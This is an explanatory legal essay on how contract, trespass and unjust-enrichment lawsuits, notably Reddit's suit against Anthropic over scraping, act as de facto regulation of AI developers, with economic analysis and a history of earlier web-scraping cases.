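# Contract and terms-of-service lawsuits as regulation of AI developers

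## The three claims and how they reach AI developers

In contract and terms-of-service lawsuits, website owners, users, donors or rival companies accuse someone of breaking an agreement or of wronging them under general private law, which governs dealings between private parties. Plaintiffs now bring these suits against AI developers. Three claims recur: breach of contract, trespass to chattels (the civil wrong, or tort, of interfering with someone's movable property without permission) and unjust enrichment (a claim to recover a benefit that would be unfair for the defendant to keep). None of these claims comes from a law about AI, but the outcomes affect what developers may collect and where they may send their software.

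On June 4, 2025, the discussion site Reddit brought all three claims against Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in a California state court. Reddit alleges that Anthropic trained Claude on text it got by scraping, the automated copying of content from websites. Reddit also sued for unfair competition and interference with its user contracts, but not for copyright infringement (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Reddit v. Anthropic Complaint (PDF)*, 2025). According to Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), an Anthropic spokesperson said in July 2024 that the company had kept Reddit on its crawler's block list since mid-May, but Reddit's logs showed more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the months that followed. Anthropic disputes the claims and has promised to "defend ourselves vigorously" (O'Brien, *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude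 AI*, 2025). A federal judge returned the case to state court in March 2026, and it remains there.

Reddit chose not to bring a copyright claim. Its users write the posts, which makes the company an awkward plaintiff in an infringement suit. Copyright law also has the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that fair use is no defence to a breach of contract. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said state law gives websites "more levers".

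### Where developers meet private law

AI developers need text to train their models, and much of the best text is on other people's websites. Reddit cites a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers listed more than fifty Reddit forums as sources of high-quality training data. Anyone who copies such pages in bulk uses the website's servers, usually under its terms of service, the contract it offers visitors or users.

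Developers also send AI agents to websites to search, buy or fill in forms on a user's behalf, and these agents run into the same terms. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* among the companies whose terms restrict automated access. It argues that these rules suit the old scrapers, which did things no human visitor could do, but fit badly with an agent that does only what its user could do by hand. This is an argument for changing the rules, and until they change, developers still have to reckon with them.

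When developers sell access to their models, they are the ones writing the terms and advertising the service, and their customers can sue them. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports one such case, a proposed class action over how much use the more expensive Claude subscriptions allow. A federal magistrate judge in California narrowed the case but let it proceed, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading".

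### What a plaintiff must prove

California law matters most here, because Reddit, Anthropic and many other parties to these disputes have their headquarters in the state.

**Contract.** California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 303. Breach of Contract* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), requires a plaintiff to prove that the parties made a contract, that the plaintiff did what it required or had an excuse, that the defendant broke it, and that the breach was a substantial factor in causing harm. In website cases, the parties usually dispute whether a contract exists, because a contract requires assent and few people read terms of service.

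Courts sort online terms by how the visitor supposedly agreed to them. Clickwrap terms require the visitor to click a box or button to agree. Browsewrap terms purport to bind anyone who uses the site. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, noted that courts routinely enforce clickwrap and consistently decline to enforce browsewrap. Sign-in wrap terms fall between the two and are linked from a notice near a button. They bind a visitor only if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the visitor does something that unambiguously shows assent.

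Judges apply this test strictly. Katherine Chabolla bought a ClassPass gym subscription through a series of screens, one of which said "By signing up you agree" above a button marked "Continue". The majority found no assent, partly because the words and the button did not match. Judge Bybee dissented, concluding that she had agreed three times. Two months later, Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), which followed the same precedents, and a separate opinion arguing that those precedents were wrong to demand such explicit warnings. The disagreement continues, and *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, covers a later case about three more ClassPass screens.

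These cases all involved consumers trying to escape an arbitration clause, and it is not obvious how far the rulings apply to a company with lawyers and many crawlers. The test is what a reasonably prudent internet user would notice on the screen. A crawler can't notice anything, so a court has to consider what its operators knew. Reddit argues that Anthropic accepted the user agreement every time its bots visited. On its own, that is a browsewrap theory, and Rijo reports that Anthropic's counsel called it "an allegation of a bargain".

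**Trespass to chattels.** This claim does not require the defendant's assent, but the plaintiff must show that it did not consent to the interference. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2101. Trespass to Chattels* (2025), the plaintiff must also show that it owned or had a right to possess the property, that the defendant intentionally interfered with it or damaged it, and that harm resulted. For computers, the notes to the instruction quote a 2022 California appeal ruling that requires damage or disruption to the system itself. Unwanted visits that leave the server working as before are therefore not enough in California. Many other states also require some kind of harm.

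**Unjust enrichment** requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the plaintiff's expense. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 375. Restitution From Transferee Based on Quasi-Contract or Unjust Enrichment* (2025) define benefit broadly enough to include saving someone an expense, and the defendant need not have acted unlawfully. California courts disagree about whether the claim exists. The same notes quote decisions that allow it and decisions that call it a principle behind other remedies. Seyedin-Noor, Ketroser and Korr's *California's Unjust Treatment Of Unjust Enrichment* (2023) traces the split and cites a 2020 ruling for Apple that no such cause of action exists. In the stricter courts, a plaintiff has to bring the claim as quasi-contract, an obligation that the law imposes where the parties made no agreement.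 Reddit pleaded unjust enrichment as a fallback in case its contract claim fails.

### Robots.txt, remedies and the neighbouring statutes

Many sites also publish robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. Pattison and colleagues describe compliance as voluntary, though they say that most scrapers have complied and still do. The file is not a contract that anyone signs, and it cannot block software that ignores it. It can still matter in court, as evidence that the owner did not consent or because a developer has made promises about it. Reddit bases part of its unfair competition claim on Anthropic's public statement that it honours robots.txt, according to *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the 2026 ruling.

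A plaintiff who wins can seek several remedies. Contract damages compensate for the loss caused by the breach. In trespass to chattels, the owner recovers only the actual loss from impairment or loss of use of the property. Restitution, the remedy for unjust enrichment, makes the defendant return the thing or its value. A judge can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. Reddit wants punitive damages and an injunction against any future use of its data, according to *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Allegedly Scraping Content to Train Claude AI*, an article on Legal.io.

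An injunction may also require the defendant to delete data it already holds. This could be the most expensive outcome for a developer, because removing data's influence from a trained model is harder than erasing a stored copy. Reddit makes the related complaint that Anthropic, having no licence, does not receive the automatic notices that tell paying licensees when a user deletes a post, so that they can delete it too. Reddit also quotes Claude's reply that it could not tell whether its training data included deleted posts. That reply proves little, since a chatbot cannot inspect its own training set, but the missing notices do distinguish Anthropic from the licensees.

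Federal statutes also affect these disputes. The Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, a state claim that protects essentially the same right as copyright, but a claim can survive if it has an extra element, meaning that it requires something beyond copying. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but it is doubtful whether it applies to pages that anyone can open. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, so it suits a site that has put up real barriers. In a separate complaint of October 2025, Reddit (2025) accuses the AI search company Perplexity of getting round its security systems even after a cease-and-desist letter.

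### One crawl under all three claims

Suppose a developer's crawler copies a million public pages from a cooking forum without opening an account or clicking on anything. A small link at the bottom of every page leads to terms that forbid scraping and commercial use.

The breach is plain if a contract exists, but there probably is no contract. In the closest authority, *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc* (2014), summarised on FindLaw, the Ninth Circuit held that a link to the terms at the bottom of every page does not give constructive notice unless something more alerts visitors or makes them act. The forum would have to show that the developer actually knew of the terms and then acted in a way that signified acceptance.

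Harm is also hard to prove. If a page averages two megabytes and the forum pays five cents a gigabyte for delivery, a crawl of one million pages costs it $100. A claim for a lost licence fee could be far larger. Reddit can make that claim because Google and OpenAI pay it for access, but a cooking forum that has never sold a licence would struggle to prove that anyone would have bought one.

A trespass claim doesn't require the developer to have clicked to accept the forum's terms, but it does depend on how much load the crawl puts on the server. A million pages spread over thirty days come to one request every 2.6 seconds, which an ordinary web server handles without strain. The same crawl done in an hour makes about 278 requests a second, and a small forum may well go down. The claim therefore depends far more on the speed of the crawl than on what the developer does with the text, and a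 developer that crawls slowly enough can train on every page without committing trespass. A forum that rents space from a hosting company may also have trouble showing that it possesses the servers.

Unjust enrichment fits the forum's grievance best, because the developer got useful text and paid nothing for it. The forum doesn't have to prove that the developer clicked to accept its terms or crashed its servers. The developer will answer that the forum gives the same pages free to every reader, and that the value came from the cooks who wrote the recipes. It will also argue that the claim is really a copyright claim. In Reddit's case the judge rejected that last argument because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, but the forum in this example has no such safeguards.

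Small changes in the facts move the claims in different directions:

| If, in addition... | Contract | Trespass to chattels | Unjust enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt excludes the crawler | Some evidence of notice, still no click | Better proof that the owner did not consent | Keeping the text looks less fair |
| the forum sends a letter quoting its terms and the crawl continues | Actual notice; assent by conduct becomes arguable | Consent is plainly absent; harm is still needed | The developer cannot plead ignorance |
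| the developer opened an account and clicked "I agree" | Strong | Harm is still needed | Weaker, since a contract covers the matter |
| the crawl knocks the site offline | Larger damages, if a contract exists | Strong | Little change |

### In what sense this is regulation

A judgment binds only the parties to the case, but it begins to work as regulation when it yields a general rule and other developers change their conduct to follow it. Terms of service are already general, since one text addresses every visitor, and Pattison and colleagues discuss them under the heading "private regulation". A ruling on such terms can matter to companies that were not parties to the case. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*, another law firm's note on the Reddit decision, observes that many AI models were trained on similarly scraped data and that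 other plaintiffs may now bring such claims.

Some developers have changed their practices. Google and OpenAI took licences from Reddit that require them to respect users' deletions, and Anthropic said it had blocked its crawler from the site. But the licences came before the 2025 suit, and a steady, lawful supply of fresh posts is worth buying anyway, so it is hard to say how much the threat of litigation contributed to these changes.

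No legislature chose this effect, and nobody shaped the doctrines behind it with language models in mind. In 1760, Lord Mansfield was already ordering people to return money they could not justly keep. Trespass to chattels began with people carrying off one another's goods. In 1996 a California court, quoting the torts scholar William Prosser, thought it survived largely as "a little brother of conversion", the tort of treating another's property as one's own. No public body weighed what training data is worth to society against what scraping costs a website. The plaintiffs may intend the effect, though. Reddit told the court that it sued partly to establish that "even in the age of AI, there must be rules".

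## When lawsuits can do the work of regulation

Lawsuits usually come after the harm and safety regulations before it, but both can make a company more careful. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell (1983) argued that four things determine which one suits a given risk: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The paper, published in its final version in 1984, remains the usual starting point for this question.

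Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, lets x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A company that must pay h whenever an accident happens faces the same sum, so it chooses that level of care. Under this rule, called strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, and the same is true for breach of contract. But the result depends on the company expecting to pay all of h, and it often has good reason to expect to pay less.

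### Scraping and a large accident under Shavell's test

Website owners can see scraping bots in their server logs, pay the bandwidth bills and know roughly what a licence for their pages would sell for. An agency would have to collect those facts site by site. Victims of a large accident would know much less. If an AI system helped someone shut down the computers of every hospital in a region, the victims would know only that the computers had stopped. The developer would know far more about the model than any regulator, which is a point in favour of liability, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever has the best information. But victims also need information to win in court. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to trace harms to particular design choices, especially since companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk.

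The two cases differ more in whether the developer can pay for the damage. Scraping a website rarely does more damage than a large developer can afford, but a catastrophe might. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and a $500 million testing programme would cut its probability from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The programme prevents $800 million of expected harm, so it is worth the money. But a developer with $20 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the programme reduces its expected loss by only $160 million, and it will skip the testing.

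Economists call such an injurer judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental liability. One remedy is insurance, because premiums charge the company for the risk in advance. The law has to make the insurance compulsory, since a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses it will never pay. Small firms become judgment-proof much sooner than big developers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the problem as acute among companies that sell AI legal advice, many of which are young and short of money.

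Private claims over scraping look weakest when judged by the chance that the scraper escapes suit. A site owner may not be able to tell who sent a bot, and a small site has little reason to find out. The cooking forum's $100 bandwidth bill does not justify hiring a lawyer. A million such forums would together lose $100 million and might not file a single suit. As Shavell points out, plaintiffs sue for the money they expect to win, whereas society benefits from the deterrence, and the two can differ greatly. The textbook correction is to raise damages to h/q, where h is the harm and q is the probability that the injurer has to pay. A scraper with a one in ten chance of being caught should then pay ten times the harm. Contract damages do not allow this multiplier.

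Victims of a large accident have strong reason to sue, but they may be unable to prove who caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* adds that AI harms tend to be systemic and may be only risks of future harm, which makes them poorly suited to damages claims.

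Lawsuits over scraping have an administrative cost advantage over regulation, because courts spend nothing until somebody sues, while an agency would have to watch an enormous number of mostly harmless crawls. But the suits that do happen are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes an estimate that the US vaccine injury programme, which compensates people outside the tort system, delivers 85 percent of its money to victims. In a catastrophic accident, administrative costs hardly matter compared with the harm.

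Liability works fairly well for a scraping dispute between two large companies but badly for small websites, because they won't sue. A catastrophic accident calls for regulation on at least two of Shavell's four grounds, which agrees with his view that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators know too little about the risk and that injurers may escape suit or payment, and concludes that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation.

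Some scholars think liability should play a much larger part in governing AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that tort law should mostly fill gaps until administrative regulation arrives. Weil argues that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI while third parties bear most of the risk, and that liability puts that risk back on the developer. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that liability alone does not solve public good problems, where everyone benefits from something regardless of who pays for it. The disagreement is largely about whether courts can trace the harm and developers can pay for it. It also concerns tort, where a complete stranger to the developer can sue.

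### Paying for a breach or bargaining for permission

The choice of remedy can matter as much as the verdict. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways to protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price that a court or another public body sets. An injunction protects a website with a property rule, and damages protect it with a liability rule.

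Suppose a site's terms forbid scraping and bind the developer. The pages are worth $50 million to the developer, and a court would put the site's loss at $10 million. If the site can recover only damages, the developer scrapes, pays the $10 million and comes out $40 million ahead. In the words of *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986), people in the developer's position "compel transfers to themselves and pay damages". If the site can get an injunction, the developer has to bargain. Any price between $10 million and $50 million leaves both sides better off than no deal, and if they split the difference, the site receives $30 million.

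The scraping goes ahead under both rules, but an injunction changes who gets the profit and lets the site attach conditions, such as the deletion duties in Reddit's licences. It can also stop the scraping if the court has underestimated the loss. Perhaps the site would not accept less than $60 million, because its users would leave in disgust. An injunction would then prevent harmful scraping that $10 million in damages would allow. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner who says his land is worth $12,000 to him although neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love the place, and a court has no good way to find out.

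Property rules fail differently, because bargains can collapse. In Calabresi and Melamed's main example, a town wants to turn a tract called Guidacres into a park. Its 1,000 owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, and 100,000 townspeople would pay an average of $100 each for the park, or $10 million. The park is therefore worth $2 million more than the land. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 to get a share of that surplus, the total price passes $10 million and the town gives up. Eminent domain solves this by letting the state take the land and pay an officially set price.

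A developer collecting training data deals with far more owners than the town does. If each negotiation took $500 of staff time, negotiating with a million websites would cost $500 million before the developer had paid for a single page. That is a reason to let developers scrape small sites and pay a set fee. Unlike the town, which needs every plot, a developer can leave out a website whose owner holds out, so a single owner has little bargaining power before training. The owner has much more afterwards if a judge may order the developer to remove the site's data from a finished model, because the developer will then pay almost anything up to the cost of retraining.

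### What the defenders say

A plaintiff needs only a lawyer to bring a common-law claim, which rests on law developed by judges, and can do so without the statute, budget and political will that a regulator needs. This looks like a large advantage when lawmakers are doing nothing or trying to stop others from acting. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) defended liability against proposals for a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulations, which Weil thought would leave "a regulatory vacuum".

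Americans have plenty of experience with private enforcement, but mostly of rules written by a legislature. Farhang's *The Litigation State* counts 1.65 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws over a decade, 97 percent of them brought by private parties. Congress deliberately encouraged these suits, partly to get its way against opposing presidents, by including private rights of action in statutes, which let private parties sue under them. *Legislating for Litigation*, an article in the California Law Review, finds that Congress gave more than twice as much attention in hearings to the parts of regulatory statutes that relied heavily on lawsuits, and wrote those parts in about twice the detail. A website's terms of service get no such hearings. The record therefore shows that private suits can enforce rules at scale, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they can supply good rules.

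Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, explains that private suits add people and money to enforcement, and that those affected by a violation are often the first to notice it. Private suits also make up for agency slack, the tendency of regulators to enforce too little because of political pressure, lobbying or laziness. Stephenson cites a study in which lobbying by nuclear power companies made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission significantly less likely to take enforcement action. An AI developer would find it harder to win over every website, customer and competitor that might sue than to lobby one agency.

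The political scientist Robert Kagan traces the American tendency to litigate to distrust of officials. He uses the term "adversarial legalism" for making and carrying out policy through formal legal disputes that the parties and their lawyers control. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, Kagan says that the threat of a lawsuit makes officials follow their statutes more closely.

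Lawsuits can also expose facts through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can make the other produce documents and answer questions under oath. Stancil (2018), in *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation*, treats this as a benefit to society and weighs it against the costs. A developer in a scraping case might have to hand over crawl logs, records of its training data and staff emails about them, none of which it would normally publish. The public may still learn little, because judges often allow companies to keep such documents confidential and a settlement can end the case before anyone discusses them in open court.

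Even when there are many lawsuits, they reach few offenders directly. Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer (2011), in *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States*, estimate that about 1 percent of the private employers subject to Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, faced a federal suit under it in 2004. The law therefore works only if those suits also influence the employers that aren't sued. By contrast, only a small number of companies train the most advanced AI models, so each can expect to be sued fairly often.

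### What the critics say

The main objection to regulating through lawsuits is that nobody elected the plaintiffs. Viscusi (2002), in *Regulation through Litigation*, a collection prompted by suits over cigarettes, guns and breast implants, describes litigation as financial leverage that forces companies to accept negotiated policies with less public input than government regulation would have. The standard example is the 1998 tobacco settlement, which the law professor Andrew Morriss, in Illinois News Bureau's *New book says lawsuits cutting voters out of public policy decisions*, describes as a hefty increase in cigarette taxes, worth more than $200 billion over 25 years, that lawyers arranged without lawmakers. Yet state attorneys general, most of whom are elected, brought those cases. The objection applies more strongly to a plaintiff such as Reddit, which answers to its shareholders.

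The rules also depend on who happens to sue. Burbank and colleagues summarize critics' complaints that private litigants choose and frame the issues to suit their own interests, and that judges with no special training then make policy one case at a time. A court might think differently about scraping if the plaintiff were a support forum for cancer patients instead of a company that sells its users' posts to Google, or if the defendant were a university archiving public web pages. A precedent won against an AI developer could also affect such a university.

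Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make errors, the risk of litigation discourages firms from entering a market or innovating. They suggest safety standards that reduce, or in some situations remove, the liability of firms that comply. The disagreement within the Ninth Circuit over whether a customer accepted terms by pressing "Continue" is an example of the uncertainty about how courts will rule that concerns them.

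Judges can try to solve the problem by supervising a defendant themselves, but according to a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), "Courts are not very good at acting like agencies." Asked what role litigation should play in regulation, Kagan told The Regulatory Review "As little as possible", though he considers it essential against companies that persistently or seriously break the rules.

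### Why contract is harder still

Most of this literature concerns tort or suits under statutes. Contract has further limits because the parties control it. Under the rule of privity, a contract generally binds only its parties and can be enforced only by them or by outsiders they meant to benefit. Even if Reddit's terms bind Anthropic, they give no right to sue to a stranger whom Claude harms.

A party can also waive its rights. Justice William Brennan wrote in a 1983 opinion, which Burbank and colleagues quote, that a plaintiff's decision to settle or drop most private-law claims "is of little public concern". That is sensible enough when the claim is for a lost licence fee, but when the contract contains a safety rule, one company can choose not to enforce the rule, perhaps in return for payment. The parties can also renegotiate, so a developer and a customer who agreed on safety testing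 this year may delete the clause next year without telling anyone.

Calabresi and Melamed describe a similar difficulty with pollution. When a man sells his land to a polluter, his neighbours' land loses value. The neighbours could in theory pay him not to sell, but there are too many of them to organise, so the best answer may be to forbid the sale. Some safety rules likewise have to forbid a bargain that both parties want. Contract law can't easily do this, since it relies on those parties to object.

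Contract damages can also be too small to deter a breach that endangers the public, because they are based on the customer's loss. A speaker in the Federalist Society's panel discussion *Private Attorneys General* called the remedy for breach of contract "purely individual". Suppose a developer promises a business customer that it will test every model before release. Skipping one test saves the developer $5 million, costs the customer $200,000 and exposes the public to $80 million of expected harm. The developer owes the customer $200,000 and still saves $4.8 million.

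Developers can reduce even this small sum, because they usually write the contract. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* reports that AI legal-service providers frequently limit their liability in their own terms. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley have also questioned whether courts would enforce the terms that developers attach to their models to restrict users.

### Four predictions

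If this theory is right, the record of private suits against AI developers should show the following.

1. Developers respond more to the threat of an injunction than to the threat of damages. Where plaintiffs can win only modest sums, developers keep scraping and treat any payment as a business expense. Developers who gave up valuable data over small claims would be evidence against this, or a sign that they care more about their reputation than the theory allows.

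2. Large platforms with data to sell bring most of the scraping suits, and most of those suits end in licences or payments. A steady run of successful suits by small websites would count against the theory.

3. Crawler operators obey website terms more often when site owners can identify them and when they have assets to lose. If anonymous scrapers and famous companies behave alike, the threat of a lawsuit is probably doing little.

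4. Suits with a safety aim mostly fail on whether the plaintiff was a party to any promise and lost anything when the developer broke it. Courts seldom get as far as deciding whether the developer did something dangerous. A judgment that made a developer change its safety practices for the benefit of outsiders would be strong evidence that contract can do more than the theory suggests.

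## Court rulings on scraping before generative AI, 2000 to 2022

Website owners began suing scrapers in the late 1990s over pages of auction listings and ticket prices. They relied mainly on trespass to chattels at first, then on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and finally on contract, shifting as judges narrowed each claim. These periods overlap because plaintiffs usually pleaded several claims at once.

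### Trespass to chattels

Bidder's Edge, a company of 22 people, ran a website that let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69 percent of the items in its database came from eBay, and its crawler sent eBay some 100,000 requests a day. The two companies failed to agree on a licence in 1999, mainly because eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search eBay only when a customer ran a search, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings in advance. eBay then blocked 169 internet addresses it thought the crawler was using. Bidder's Edge got round the blocks with proxy servers, intermediary computers that hide where a request comes from.

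eBay sued on nine grounds, and breach of contract was not one of them. It was unclear whether Bidder's Edge had ever accepted eBay's user agreement, or whether the version in force when it started crawling banned robots at all. Ronald Whyte, a federal district judge in California, relied on trespass alone. Whyte (2000), in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc*, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial, against any automated copying of eBay's auction database without written permission.

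eBay had trouble showing harm. Bidder's Edge's crawler accounted for between 1.11 and 1.53 percent of the load on eBay's listing servers, and eBay had no evidence that it had crashed anything or driven away customers. eBay compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots marching into a shop every day. Whyte answered that the robots would be fewer than two in every hundred customers and that the other customers would not see them. He still granted the injunction, reasoning that every request used capacity that belonged to eBay and that if Bidder's Edge could crawl freely, other companies would do the same until the system slowed down or failed.

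eBay needed an injunction because damages would probably have been too small to stop the crawling. It put its damages at no more than $61,804 over ten months, and Whyte thought even this estimate flawed because it charged Bidder's Edge a share of eBay's total costs instead of the extra cost of serving the crawler. Bidder's Edge said that losing eBay's listings would cut its own value from $80 million to $70 million, so it would have had good reason to pay the damages and keep crawling, as Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule allows. Whyte warned that without an injunction a trespasser could take a "compulsory license" for as long as it kept the lawsuit going. Bidder's Edge settled and closed its site in 2001.

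After this ruling, anyone who kept scraping a site after being asked to stop risked an injunction, even if the site's servers could easily handle the load. They could still copy information by hand, because Whyte's order covered only automated queries. But the ruling came from a single trial judge, and the law firm Hogan Lovells counted its treatment of harm among the most provocative parts of the opinion.

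California's highest court considered the question of harm three years later, in a case about email. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company's employment practices to as many as 35,000 employee addresses. Intel told him to stop and tried to block him, so he switched to other computers and sent more. The lower courts ruled for Intel. The Supreme Court of California reversed in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), by four votes to three according to Holland & Knight's *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003). The emails had not damaged Intel's computers or slowed them down. Intel had lost staff time, but the majority did not count this as an injury to the computers, just as an unpleasant letter does not injure the mailbox.

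In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court did not overrule the eBay decision, which it read as based partly on the danger that other scrapers would follow. A site can therefore still sue over a crawl that threatens to impair its servers. But the court rejected Judge Whyte's broader idea that using any of a server's capacity is an injury in itself. A few months earlier, a federal judge in Los Angeles had reached the same result for crawlers in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, and a 2022 Ninth Circuit opinion cites the two rulings together in a footnote. From 2003, a scraper in California could avoid liability for trespass by crawling slowly, even if it had evaded a block, as Hamidi had to send his emails.

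### Contract without a click

A contract claim requires an agreement, but not proof that scraping slowed a server. The leading case on how a scraper can agree without clicking anything came from New York. Register.com sold internet domain names. Its agreement with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those names, required it to let the public look up who had registered each one. Verio, a web hosting company, wrote a robot that queried the database every day for new registrants, and its salespeople then contacted them by email, post and telephone. Register.com sent each query result with terms that forbade using the data for mass marketing. Verio admitted that it knew the terms but argued that it could not have accepted them, because they appeared only after Register.com had sent the data.

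In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld an injunction against Verio. Judge Pierre Leval compared Verio to a visitor at a roadside apple stand who takes a bite and only then notices a sign with the price. The visitor might owe nothing on the first day, but someone who knows about the sign and comes back every day for another apple has agreed to pay. Leval reasoned that repeated use with knowledge of the terms was assent, even without a click.

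The third judge on the panel, Fred Parker, had drafted an opinion that would have lifted most of the injunction, but he died before the court ruled. His colleagues printed the draft as an appendix. Verio also had a good argument that ICANN let registrars forbid mass marketing by email but not by post or telephone. The court answered that Verio could not enforce that limit because it was not a party to the ICANN agreement, even though ICANN had negotiated the limit for the benefit of people who used the data, as Verio did.

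The court also upheld the trespass claim, partly because other companies would probably copy Verio's robot if it went unpunished. The contract ruling has proved more useful, since a contract claim doesn't depend on how much load a crawler causes. After *Register.com*, a scraper was less exposed to contract liability if it didn't know a site's terms, but the site owner could inform it of them by letter.

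In *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, the contract claim grew stronger after Ticketmaster made its terms more prominent, while the trespass claim failed. Tickets.com sold tickets to some events itself and sent customers to Ticketmaster's pages for others. It ran crawlers over Ticketmaster's site to collect the dates, places and prices of events, which are facts that copyright does not protect. In 2000 Judge Harry Hupp dismissed the contract claim because Ticketmaster had put its terms at the bottom of the home page and had no proof that Tickets.com had seen or accepted them. Ticketmaster then posted a prominent notice on the home page warning that anyone who went further accepted the terms. In March 2003 Hupp dismissed the trespass claim for lack of harm but left the contract claim for trial, accepting that continuing into the site with knowledge of its conditions could form a contract.

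Consumers have fared better than scrapers. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit held that Barnes & Noble's browsewrap terms did not bind Kevin Nguyen, a shopper whose order for two discounted tablet computers the bookseller had cancelled, because he lacked notice of them. The opinion is consistent with *Register.com*, and cites that case against Verio as an example of courts enforcing browsewrap against people who actually knew the terms. A company whose employees have read the terms is therefore in a much weaker position than a shopper who has not.

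European law strengthened contract claims in a different way. PR Aviation, a Dutch company, ran a price comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited automated extraction of data for commercial purposes. The Dutch courts found that Ryanair's data was covered by neither copyright nor the EU's special database right, which protects substantial investment in a database. The EU Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) that Ryanair was therefore free to set stricter terms than it could have for a protected database.

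The explanation is that the EU's Database Directive gives owners of qualifying databases a property right and, in exchange, gives their lawful users certain freedoms that no contract can remove, such as copying insubstantial parts. The court held that those freedoms apply only to databases that the directive protects. An airline with an unprotected list of flights may therefore forbid copying that the owner of a protected database would have to allow. Only national law limits the terms it can set, and national laws differ. According to *As Everyone Expected Years Ago* (2022), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, Spanish law treats contractual bans on collecting public data as void. In countries without such a rule, a scraper that has accepted a site's terms cannot use the directive to escape a ban on copying an unprotected database.

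### The CFAA

Around 2010 American websites turned to the CFAA, which seemed to avoid the weaknesses of both common-law claims. Congress wrote the statute in the 1980s to deal with hackers, but it also lets private parties sue. A plaintiff must show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion, but need not prove a contract or a slowed server. The defendant could also be prosecuted, because the same act can be a crime.

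*Craigslist v. 3Taps* was the high point for website owners. 3Taps copied classified advertisements from Craigslist and supplied them to other companies, including PadMapper, a site that displayed flats for rent on a map. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but 3Taps switched to others. Although anyone could read the advertisements without an account, Judge Charles Breyer refused in 2013 to dismiss the CFAA claim, holding that the owner of a public website can withdraw permission from a particular visitor. While this ruling stood, a site could do so with a letter and a block. 3Taps settled in 2015 for $1 million, which Craigslist had to pass on to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had opposed Craigslist's reading of the statute.

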